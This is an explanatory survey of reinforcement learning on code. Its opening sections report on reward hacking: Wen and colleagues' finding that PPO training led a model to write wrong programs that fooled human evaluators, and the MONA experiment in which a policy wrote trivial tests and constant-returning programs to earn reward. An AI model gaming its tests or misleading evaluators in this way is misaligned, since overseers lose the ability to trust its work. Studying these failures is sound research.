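The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate APPS solutions, then trained it with PPO. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the model's programs for 250 problems without knowing whether each program came from before or after PPO. They could write and run their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

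After the model was trained, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, though correctness barely rose. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, their approval rate for the wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount while correctness stayed nearly constant, so almost all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Approving one more wrong program adds an approval and an error, whereas approving one more correct program adds an approval and removes an error.

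Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the later programs, even though they weren't getting careless. They spent slightly longer on those programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Ten people is a small sample, though, and the p-value for the increase in errors was 0.049, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program was accepted despite passing only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% and was rejected. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests and less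 on reading the code. These programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Researchers can also use withheld tests to check a method for detecting bad programs. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on the model's activations, a technique that had detected wrong programs from a deliberately sabotaged model with an AUROC of 99.3%. On wrong programs from their own model, which nobody had set out to make misleading, the probe did little better than chance. A detector developed on deliberate sabotage evidently didn't carry over to this model.

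### The same training with the full tests

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a control that trains on R\* itself, with evaluators judging 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, and approval and false approvals rose much less than under R^train. On programming, the evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

So the training procedure could teach the model to write better programs when they earned more reward. This makes it unlikely that correctness stayed flat in the main experiment because of a faulty implementation. The control also suggests that the misleading programs came from the gaps in R^train rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Some of the improvement may be illusory, though, because the APPS tests used for training and for measurement accept many of the same kinds of wrong program.

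Weak tests do not always do this much harm. Zhang's small models scored almost the same on held-out tasks whether they had trained on MBPP's few original tests or on the extended suite. Wen's two tests were probably a worse reward because the team had chosen the ones that the model's programs already passed most often, which catch few of its mistakes. APPS problems are also much harder than MBPP's, and when a model rarely finds a full solution, most of the programs that earn the reward will handle only the easy inputs.

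### Errors in the experiment

Wen and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on questions about long stories and again reported more approval without more correctness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the released code and found serious problems with this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward answers for being plausibly argued but not for being correct.

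They then reran one version of the experiment with the full stories, a newer language model and more realistic prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the policy no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, yet there was still no sign of the original effect. Because the effect disappeared with a change of model and prompts, it is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

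The programming half had milder problems. Its code cut prompts off at 384 tokens, which removed the end of roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that truncation and limited information were part of a realistic setup, but the paper doesn't mention either.

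The length limit might explain the missing helper functions, but not why wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. That is the expected result of rewarding programs for passing two easy tests. And if the R\* run had the same limits, correctness improved despite them. The programming result therefore looks sounder than the story result, but its size is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with complete problem descriptions.

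### MONA: a model that writes its own tests

In the APPS experiment, the tests in the reward were weak but fixed. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studied a policy that could weaken the tests in its own reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had in mind future tasks where developers can only partly judge the work and rely on the AI system for some of the evaluation.

Each episode has two steps. In the first, the policy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests for it. A frozen copy of the same model rates each test on whether its input is valid and its expected output is correct, but the copy's instructions don't mention how much of the problem the tests cover. In the second step, the policy writes a program, and the reward is the fraction of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The rating of the tests counts a tenth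 as much as this reward.

The team started from MBPP, rewrote its ambiguous problems and added new ones, giving 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem also had ten to twenty *ground-truth tests*, which were not used in the reward. In the prompt, the team told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because the model could already solve such problems and training would otherwise have had little to improve.

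At first, ordinary reinforcement learning improved the programs. After 300 to 400 training steps the model made fewer obvious mistakes, but its tests were already getting narrower. For a problem that required capitalising the first and last letters of each word in a string, none of its test inputs had more than one word. By about 500 steps it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and ten copies of a test whose input, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], was already sorted. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant.

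This is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without accomplishing the task. The training reward was high but the score on the ground-truth tests was low, so a developer who could see only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded.

### What myopic training changes

The paper's remedy, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), changes which rewards can influence which step. Let r₁ be the reward for the tests and r₂ the reward for the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the test-writing to increase

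$$r_1+\mathbb{E}[r_2]$$

so tests that make the next step easier get credit for it. MONA adjusts the test-writing to increase r₁ alone and the program-writing to increase r₂ alone. In practice, the team cut each two-step episode into two one-step episodes and then applied the usual policy gradient. This is the "myopic" part. Any foresight has to come from the approval included in r₁, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for what follows.

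Suppose the policy can write either ten varied tests or ten copies of an easy test. The rater scores the varied tests at 0.9, but the copies at only 0.6 because the repetition looks odd. If the policy writes the varied tests, it then writes a 200-character program that passes 80% of them. If it writes the copies, it then writes a 50-character program that passes them all.

| Tests | r₁ (rating × 0.1) | Fraction passed | Length penalty | r₁ + r₂ |
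|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.09 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.49 |
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.06 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training compares the totals in the last column and reinforces the copies. Even if the rater gave the copies zero, their total would still be higher, at 0.90 to 0.49. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.06 when it trains the test-writing, so it reinforces the varied tests.

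The real experiment had the same result. Over ten training runs per method, the MONA agents earned less training reward than ordinary agents but scored higher on the ground-truth tests. On the sorting problem, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Both methods used the same rewards, and both kinds of agent tried the trivial tests during training, so the difference came from what the training reinforced.

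It is less clear why MONA's agents kept writing good tests. In the podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan pointed out to Lindner, one of the paper's authors, that a trivial test can be perfectly correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give MONA no reason to prefer varied tests. Lindner replied that the model would then probably have kept its initial habit of writing reasonable tests. But he thought the main reason for the good tests was that the rater also somewhat preferred fuller ones, although its instructions didn't ask for them. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a fair stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests strange without knowing what they are for. That is plausible, but it means the method's success in this experiment may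 depend on a preference that nobody designed or measured.

### The price of short sight

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the second step, the policy can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, though more often with ordinary training. The length penalty was meant to discourage it, because a program with a special case for every test is long. But under ordinary training, the same penalty also increases the reward for writing trivial tests, because shorter programs can pass them. Returning A rather than sorted(A) saves eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this probably made the hacking in their experiment stronger.

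MONA also gives up some good strategies along with the bad ones. A step whose value the overseer can't see earns no approval, even if it would have led to an excellent result. The paper's example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players and turned out to be brilliant. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still usually notice and fix reward hacking in them.

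Trying to improve the approval by basing it on results can undo the protection. In another experiment in the paper, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. The hacking returned when the team based the approval for a summary on how well a frozen model scored when it made the decision instead. By the same logic, rating tests by how well a frozen model's programs do on them would reward easy tests again.

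Approval learned from examples may have the opposite problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested it in a small grid world from the original MONA paper, where an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original team's results with perfect approval. Heath's run had 1,536 training steps, while the original had about a million, so the low score may be due more to the short training than to learned approval.

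### How far the yardstick can be trusted

Gaps in the APPS tests matter less to the central finding of Wen and colleagues, an 18-point rise in the false-approval rate, than to their finding about correctness. The false-approval rate counts only programs that failed at least one test, and a program that fails a sound test is certainly wrong, so tests that miss errors don't inflate the rate. Tests that reject correct programs could inflate it, for instance on problems with several valid outputs, but to explain the rise they would have to reject more correct programs after training than before. Measured correctness stayed flat, but true correctness could have fallen if training made the model better at writing wrong programs that pass all the tests.

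MONA's ground-truth tests have a different weakness, because a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote the problems and produced the tests and solutions. To remove ambiguous problems, the team sampled 20 solutions to each one, grouped them by which tests they passed, and kept the problem only if the largest group was much larger than the next. This selects for agreement among Gemini's solutions, so a misreading that most of them shared could become the official answer. Such errors could shift both agents' scores, but they can hardly explain the gap between a program that sorts a list and one that returns a constant.

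Applying these results to tasks without an oracle is harder to justify. Wen's evaluators could run the programs they were judging, and the model's reward imitated how they did so. Someone judging a policy proposal has no equivalent check, which might make it easier for a model to mislead them. But the model might not learn to exploit the same weaknesses in that person's judgement. The study included only one level of expertise for each task and one time limit, so it can't show whether more expert or less hurried evaluators would also have been misled.

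The frequency of hacking is the figure least likely to carry over to other settings. Farquhar and colleagues designed their environment to elicit hacking and deliberately left coverage out of the rater's instructions, and Chandna and colleagues eliminated the effect on the story questions without changing the task. The incentive in the coding experiment is more general. Whenever a policy receives credit for later scores and can influence how strict the later scoring is, ordinary reinforcement learning favors making that scoring lenient, which raises the training reward.

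## 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning on verified problems at scale

The reinforcement-learning systems of 2022 and 2023 raised a small model's score on APPS by a fraction of a percentage point. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports much larger gains for the models o1 and o3, which write a *chain of thought* before answering. This is a long stretch of working in which the model can plan, notice a mistake and try another approach, and reinforcement learning shapes how the model uses it. These are the models' ratings in simulated contests on Codeforces:

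| Model | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 808 | 11% of contestants |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi (o1 with more training on code) | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, choosing among samples by a hand-designed procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The contests took place after the models' training data ended, and OpenAI used the full test suites with time and memory limits. The models also differ in ways that OpenAI did not disclose, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement. In training, o3 learned to check its solutions against a test oracle that it writes itself. When an answer is hard to verify, it often writes a slow but simple program for the same problem and compares the two programs' outputs on small random inputs.

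OpenAI published little about the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its training problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests and 8,000 bugs from real projects, all with answers that a program can check. Training on such problems is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen the models being trained exploit them in long runs.

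The systems of 2022 and 2023 all started by imitating human solutions. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that had only learned to predict text. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew steadily longer, although the reward did not favor longer answers. However, the base model's training text already contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

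### One training step

For programming problems, a step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of training prompts. R1-Zero used 32 per step.
2. Sample a group of completions for each prompt from the current policy. R1-Zero wrote 16 per prompt, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536.
3. Take the program out of each completion and run it on the hidden tests in a sandbox, stopping it if it exceeds the time limit.
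4. Compute the reward. DeepSeek added a score for passing the tests to a score for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
5. Compare each completion with the rest of its group and update the policy.

The tests check only the program, but the update changes the probability of every token in the completion, including the reasoning. Running the tests is slow, so DeepSeek runs them while the model is still generating other completions.

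The comparison in the last step uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). Like PPO, it is a policy-gradient method with a clipped update. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from a partial completion. That is hard when a model may retract on page ten what it wrote on page two. GRPO drops the network and gives completion i, in a group of G, the *advantage*

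$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

Suppose two of eight programs pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. The update makes the two passing programs more likely and the other six less likely.

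GRPO's main benefit over PPO seems to be that it uses fewer computing resources. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO when run with PPO's usual settings, but came close after careful tuning.

DeepSeek generates 8,192 completions at a time and uses them for 16 updates, so by the last update the policy has changed 15 times since it generated them. Clipping limits the harm this does by not rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set factor. That factor was 1.2 in PPOCoder and 11 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that a tighter limit discarded the training signal from too many tokens.

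### What the standard deviation changes

Some methods leave out the division by the standard deviation, and one, MaxRL, divides by the mean instead. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, put these variants into a common form. For a group of eight, the advantages of a passing and a failing program are:

| Programs that pass | No division (Dr. GRPO) | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
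| 1 of 8 | +0.88, −0.13 | +2.65, −0.38 | +7.00, −1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 | +3.00, −1.00 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.14, −1.00 |

The choice changes what the training maximises. Let p be the probability that the policy passes on a given prompt. Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, the gradient of the expected return on that prompt. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's update follows

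$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

and MaxRL's follows ∇p/p = ∇log p. GRPO therefore doesn't quite maximise expected return. It gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. At p = 0.01 the weight is about 10, compared with 2 at p = 0.5.

This extra weight can reinforce wrong programs when the tests are imperfect. If no program in a group of 16 is correct but one passes the tests anyway, its advantage is √15 ≈ 3.9, the largest possible in a group of that size. GRPO reinforces lone passes most strongly, and a lone pass is most likely to be a false positive on hard problems.

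Qu and colleagues also show that, at the moment of sampling, a group update is a small step towards a target distribution over the group. This distribution weights each completion in proportion to exp(r/σ), where r is the completion's reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with two passes out of eight, every program starts with a weight of 12.5%, and the target gives 38.5% to each passing program and 3.8% to each failing one. The 2024 probe used the same exponential rule to choose among its samples, but it applied the rule while answering a prompt and did not change the model.

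### Groups that teach nothing

If all the programs in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group has used up computing time without changing the policy, apart from any KL penalty. With an all-or-nothing reward, the probability of this is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

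If each sample passes independently with probability p, the chance that all eight samples in a group pass or all eight fail is 10% when p = 0.25, 66% when p = 0.95 and 92% when p = 0.01. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on contest problems and found that such groups typically made up between 60% and 70% of the total.

One method, DAPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DAPO with five other methods on mathematics problems. DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch. It scored 31.4% on the training problems, against 26.1% for GRPO. On held-out problems, DAPO scored 26.5%, GRPO scored 25.1%, and RLOO, which compares each completion with the average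 of the others and doesn't resample, scored 28.1%.

Resampling can't help with a problem that the model never solves. A *curriculum* makes such problems easier at first. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put two solved examples in front of half the training prompts, then reduced that share steadily to zero by the end of training. They tried this on Q, a terse language for financial databases that appears in little public code. Their reward was the fraction of tests passed, plus a bonus of 2 for passing all of them. The results on 136 held-out problems, without examples in the prompt except where stated, were:

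| | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Before, with examples in the prompt | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with the curriculum | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Ordinary GRPO with partial credit from the start taught the model to write valid code that passed a quarter of the tests but hardly ever solved a problem. With the curriculum, the model wrote valid code less often but solved five times as many problems. This model also had information the other lacked, because its examples were verified Q programs. When the team combined the method with RLOO on five kinds of puzzle, results improved greatly on three and worsened on two.

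### Partial credit and the weight of easy tests

Partial credit is another way to get a signal from groups in which every program fails, but the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from it. They also tested whether the extra signal moved the model toward correct solutions. For each of the 392 problems on which every program had failed, they obtained a correct solution from a stronger model and made one small training update from the failed programs. On average, the update hardly changed the probability of the correct solution.

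On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), partial credit scored at least one program with the wrong approach above its group's average and at least one near miss below it, so the update reinforced the wrong approach and discouraged the near miss. An all-or-nothing reward would have provided no learning signal from these groups, useful or misleading. By the end of training, models trained with the two rewards had nearly the same abilities, with the same result (solvable or not) on 97% of the training problems. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing a third of the way through training also made little difference.

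Wang and colleagues blame the number of easy tests. In 53% of their training problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that Qwen3-8B's programs already passed each one over 80% of the time. Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and 2 hard ones. A brute-force program that passes all the easy tests but neither hard one scores 18/20 = 0.90. A program with the right algorithm but a mistake in one special case passes both hard tests but only 12 of the easy ones, so it scores 14/20 = 0.70.

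Their method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The 18 easy tests then count for about 1 in total, and so do the 2 hard ones. The brute-force program now gets 1.00 and the other program 12/18 + 1 ≈ 1.67. A further factor gives still more weight to tests that few programs pass, and a separate reward for passing every test keeps full correctness as the main goal. When the model could make up to four attempts per problem, these were its scores on Codeforces problems:

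| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.7% |
| All-or-nothing, GRPO | 31.6% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 29.4% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% |
| VeRPO | 40.4% |

Rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed did worse than an all-or-nothing reward. VeRPO's headline gain over GRPO is 8.8 points, but about a third of that remains when partial credit is removed, and must come from VeRPO's other changes, such as a larger reward for solving a problem in fewer attempts. With a single attempt per problem, VeRPO's average lead over GRPO across six benchmarks was only 1.3 points.

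Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight and found no benefit, but they did not correct for the number of easy tests, as VeRPO does. One paper is not enough to show whether this correction makes partial credit worthwhile in general or only in one training setup.

### Learning to use feedback

VeRPO's four attempts follow *RLEF* in using public tests for feedback and private tests for the reward. In *RLEF*, Gehring and colleagues trained Meta's Llama models with PPO. They compared two ways of using three attempts on the CodeContests test problems: writing three programs independently, or revising one program in response to feedback. In both cases the system submitted one program.

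| Model | Three independent programs | Revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B after RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, feedback barely helped the Llama models, which often repeated their previous program. Even GPT-4o did slightly better by starting afresh than by revising. After training, the 70B model gained almost ten points from feedback. The 8B model got worse at writing independent programs, so all of its improvement came from learning to revise.

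To check that the models were using the feedback, the researchers replaced it with the results of a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired their programs much less reliably. The skill also carried over to other benchmarks. The 70B model rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ without training on problems of that kind. After training, the models' first attempts gave fewer wrong answers but ran out of time more often.

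The gain was smaller with more attempts. With 100 samples and ten submissions per problem, the 70B model's score rose from 50.3% to 54.5%, about a third of its gain with three samples. Gehring and colleagues suspect that training had made the model's programs less varied.

### SWE-RL: a reward without running anything

Contest programs are easy to run. A change to a real software project needs that project's dependencies and settings, and its tests can take a long time. DeepSeek gives slow evaluation as the reason why it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 improved less than elsewhere. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided the problem by not running the code during training. They collected bug reports from GitHub together with the fixes that developers had accepted, and rewarded the model for resembling the human fix:

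$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ \text{similarity to the human fix, from 0 to 1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A standard Python function for comparing sequences computes the similarity. It has the same weakness as the similarity measures that researchers abandoned for grading code in 2021. In the earlier example of subtracting a list's smallest number from its largest, the function gives 0.95 to the wrong program, which has a plus sign instead of a minus, and 0.31 to the correct program that sorts the list first. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage fixes that work but differ from the developer's.

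It nevertheless worked well enough to be useful. Llama 3.3 70B, given the files that needed changing and a single attempt, solved 5.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified before training and 34.8% after. Much of this gain came from better formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in a usable format. A model fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same kind of issue is a fairer comparison. It almost always got the format right and solved 29.6%.

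A stricter reward, which required an exact match with the human fix, gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because two working fixes are rarely identical.

The paper's main result, 41.0%, came from a system that generated 500 fixes per issue and chose among them by running tests that the model had written. With 20 fixes to choose from, it solved 33.6%. The system therefore relied on tests to choose fixes, although its training used none. SWE-bench's hidden tests determined every score, so the results show that rewarding resemblance can raise a test-based score. The team did not train a model by rewarding test results on the same issues, so the paper doesn't show how the two approaches compare.

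### Testing on problems newer than the model

Models trained on tens of thousands of contest problems need to be evaluated on newer ones, which LiveCodeBench supplies. By April 2025, it had 1,055 problems labeled by date, the earliest from May 2023.

DeepSeek scored its models on problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The final model, R1, went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning:

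| Stage | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 50.0% | 1444 |
| Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of reasoning | 57.5% | 1534 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 63.5% | 1687 |
| + fine-tuning on a broader mix of data | 64.6% | 1746 |
| + reinforcement learning on a broader mix (R1) | 65.9% | 2029 |

Reinforcement learning improved both scores each time. But fine-tuning on a few thousand good examples alone beat R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning on both coding measures, although it did much worse on the AIME mathematics problems (59.0% against 77.9%). This comparison overstates what imitation can achieve without reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made the examples by cleaning up R1-Zero's own successful reasoning.

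It is easy to test a model by mistake on problems from its training data. Li and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench problems published up to 4 January 2025 and tested on the 175 that followed. This keeps the test problems out of the reinforcement learning, but one of their base models, Qwen3-4B, came out in the spring of 2025 and may already have been trained on some of them. That would affect both sides of their comparison about equally, because they compared two rewards on the same base model. It would matter more if the scores were used to measure how well the model solves new problems. VeRPO's LiveCodeBench scores cover the whole period from May 2023, so they are weaker evidence about new problems than the benchmark's name suggests.

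Test problems can also leak into a model through another model's output if it was trained on that output. DeepCoder-14B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on code, started from a model that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning. Any problem that R1 had seen could have reached DeepCoder through that reasoning. The date after which test problems are safe to use therefore depends on the training data of both the teacher and the student.

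### New ability or better odds

DeepCoder is also part of a dispute about what this training achieves. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, with k as high as 1,024. They count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it at least once in hundreds of attempts. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. This happened in both mathematics and code, including with DeepCoder on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

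A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model passes 30% of the time on half the problems and 2% of the time on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, because groups for the harder problems rarely contain a success to reinforce, while updates from the easier problems keep changing the model. Pass@1 then rises from 16% to 40%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the original model almost always solved the harder problems within 256 attempts and the trained model never does.

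Yue and colleagues tracked both scores during one GRPO run on mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

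After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, so much of the later progress was specific to the training set. The decline in pass@256 depends on the length and method of training. Three of the six methods compared matched or slightly exceeded the original model's pass@256 of 69.1% on the held-out problems. The evidence that these runs added little new ability is stronger than the evidence that such training generally reduces ability.

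For code, the paper lists which of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems a seven-billion-parameter model could solve before and after training. It solved 23 before and 20 after, including only one it had not solved before.

Yue and colleagues consider pass@k especially trustworthy for code because passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. The earlier benchmark checks contradict this, because heavy sampling turned up many wrong programs that passed. A model with more varied output has more chances to pass by accident, so false positives could account for part of the original models' lead at large k. False positives can't explain the same pattern in mathematics, where the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On one benchmark, the original model's reasoning was sound at least once on 24 of the 25 problems it had solved only rarely. Yue and colleagues did not report a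 similar check for code.

Advocates of prolonged training reply that a few hundred steps are too few to judge. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced that model every 400 steps, which let the policy move much further from its starting point. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would change their result. In their runs, more steps lowered pass@256, but sampling 32 completions per prompt instead of 8 slightly raised pass@k at large k, so the effect of more training may depend on whether it adds steps or samples.

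They did find that imitating a stronger model clearly extended the range of problems a model could solve. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning outperformed its original version at every k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines this approach with reinforcement learning. It uses pass@k to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model can solve, and adds guidance from a teacher on those problems before applying reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that reinforcement learning needn't narrow a model's range, but it does little to challenge the original claim about reinforcement learning on its own, because the new reasoning came from the teacher. The same applies to the solved examples in the Q experiment.

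*RLEF* is a better counterexample for code. Its 70B model learned from test results, without a teacher, and was still ahead of the original model at 100 samples per problem. The lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and might have vanished with thousands. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that learning over several attempts, with feedback in between, could take a model beyond what it could do at the start.

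Results from the largest training runs are also evidence against a fixed ceiling. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where a gold medal required about 360 points, OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. It would have scored 362 with 10,000 submissions. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 with only 50. OpenAI didn't compare o3 with its own base model, which may have been stronger than o1-ioi's, so the source of the improvement is unclear. But the improvement went beyond needing fewer attempts to find solutions that o1-ioi could already produce.

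The distinction often matters little to a user who wants one program. Raising the chance of a correct program from 2% to 80% is as good to them as a new ability, because one correct program in fifty is useless without a way to recognise it. The distinction matters more for further training. A model that never writes a passing program for a problem gets no reward to learn from, so a run that narrows the model's range also reduces the number of problems the next run can learn from.

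## 2025 and 2026: producing enough reliable tests

Reinforcement learning on code uses up problems quickly, and each problem needs tests that can tell a right program from a wrong one. Most such problems come from programming contests, and there aren't many. CodeContests has about 13,000, and TACO, released in 2023, has about 25,000. Many of these problems have few tests. *Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) found that 39.7% of the problems in TACO had five or fewer. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) filtered an extended version of CodeContests for reliable tests and kept 4,903 problems. Each had at least five tests, a short time limit, and a test suite that correctly classified more than 90% of known correct submissions and more than 90% of known incorrect ones.

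A new test needs an input and the correct output for it. A program can easily generate millions of inputs, but the correct outputs have to come from a reliable source. The methods of 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in which source they use.

### Tests checked by another model's program

In *AceCoder*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate both the inputs and the expected outputs of tests. They took 124,000 Python exercises from existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each as a clearly specified problem and write about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests had wrong outputs, so the team had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a program for each problem and deleted every test that the program failed. They also dropped problems with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 problems with about 16 tests each, or 1.38 million tests in all.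 GPT-4o-mini saw the exercises' original solutions when it rewrote the problems, but the team did not use them for filtering.

The filter removes a wrong test only if the stronger model's program is right. If the program is wrong, the filter removes the tests that would have exposed its mistake. Suppose the stronger model answers the median task with Program A, which mishandles lists of even length. The filter then treats the correct test [4, 1, 3, 2] → 2.5 as a hallucination and removes it. Program A passes all the remaining tests, so any model trained on them is rewarded for writing it.

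The tests were still good enough to train on. With a reward of 1 for passing all of them, 80 steps of reinforcement learning raised the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 53.0% to 78.0% on HumanEval+ and from 62.9% to 69.3% on MBPP+. But the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 86.0% on HumanEval+ before this training and 84.8% after it. Its average over all the benchmarks rose by only 0.7 points. Much of the base model's improvement probably came from learning things that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches, such as answering in the expected form. The base model didn't improve on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems (28.7% before, 28.5% after).

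### Inputs written by a program, outputs by a known solution

*Themis* starts from contest problems that already have a correct solution, so only the inputs are missing. AlphaCode's team had made new inputs by changing old ones slightly, which can break a problem's rules, for example by producing a list longer than the problem allows. Ye and colleagues instead have a language model write two small programs for each problem:

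1. A *validator* reads an input and checks it against the problem's constraints. For a problem about a row of candy boxes, it checks that there are at most 50 boxes and that every color is red, green or blue.
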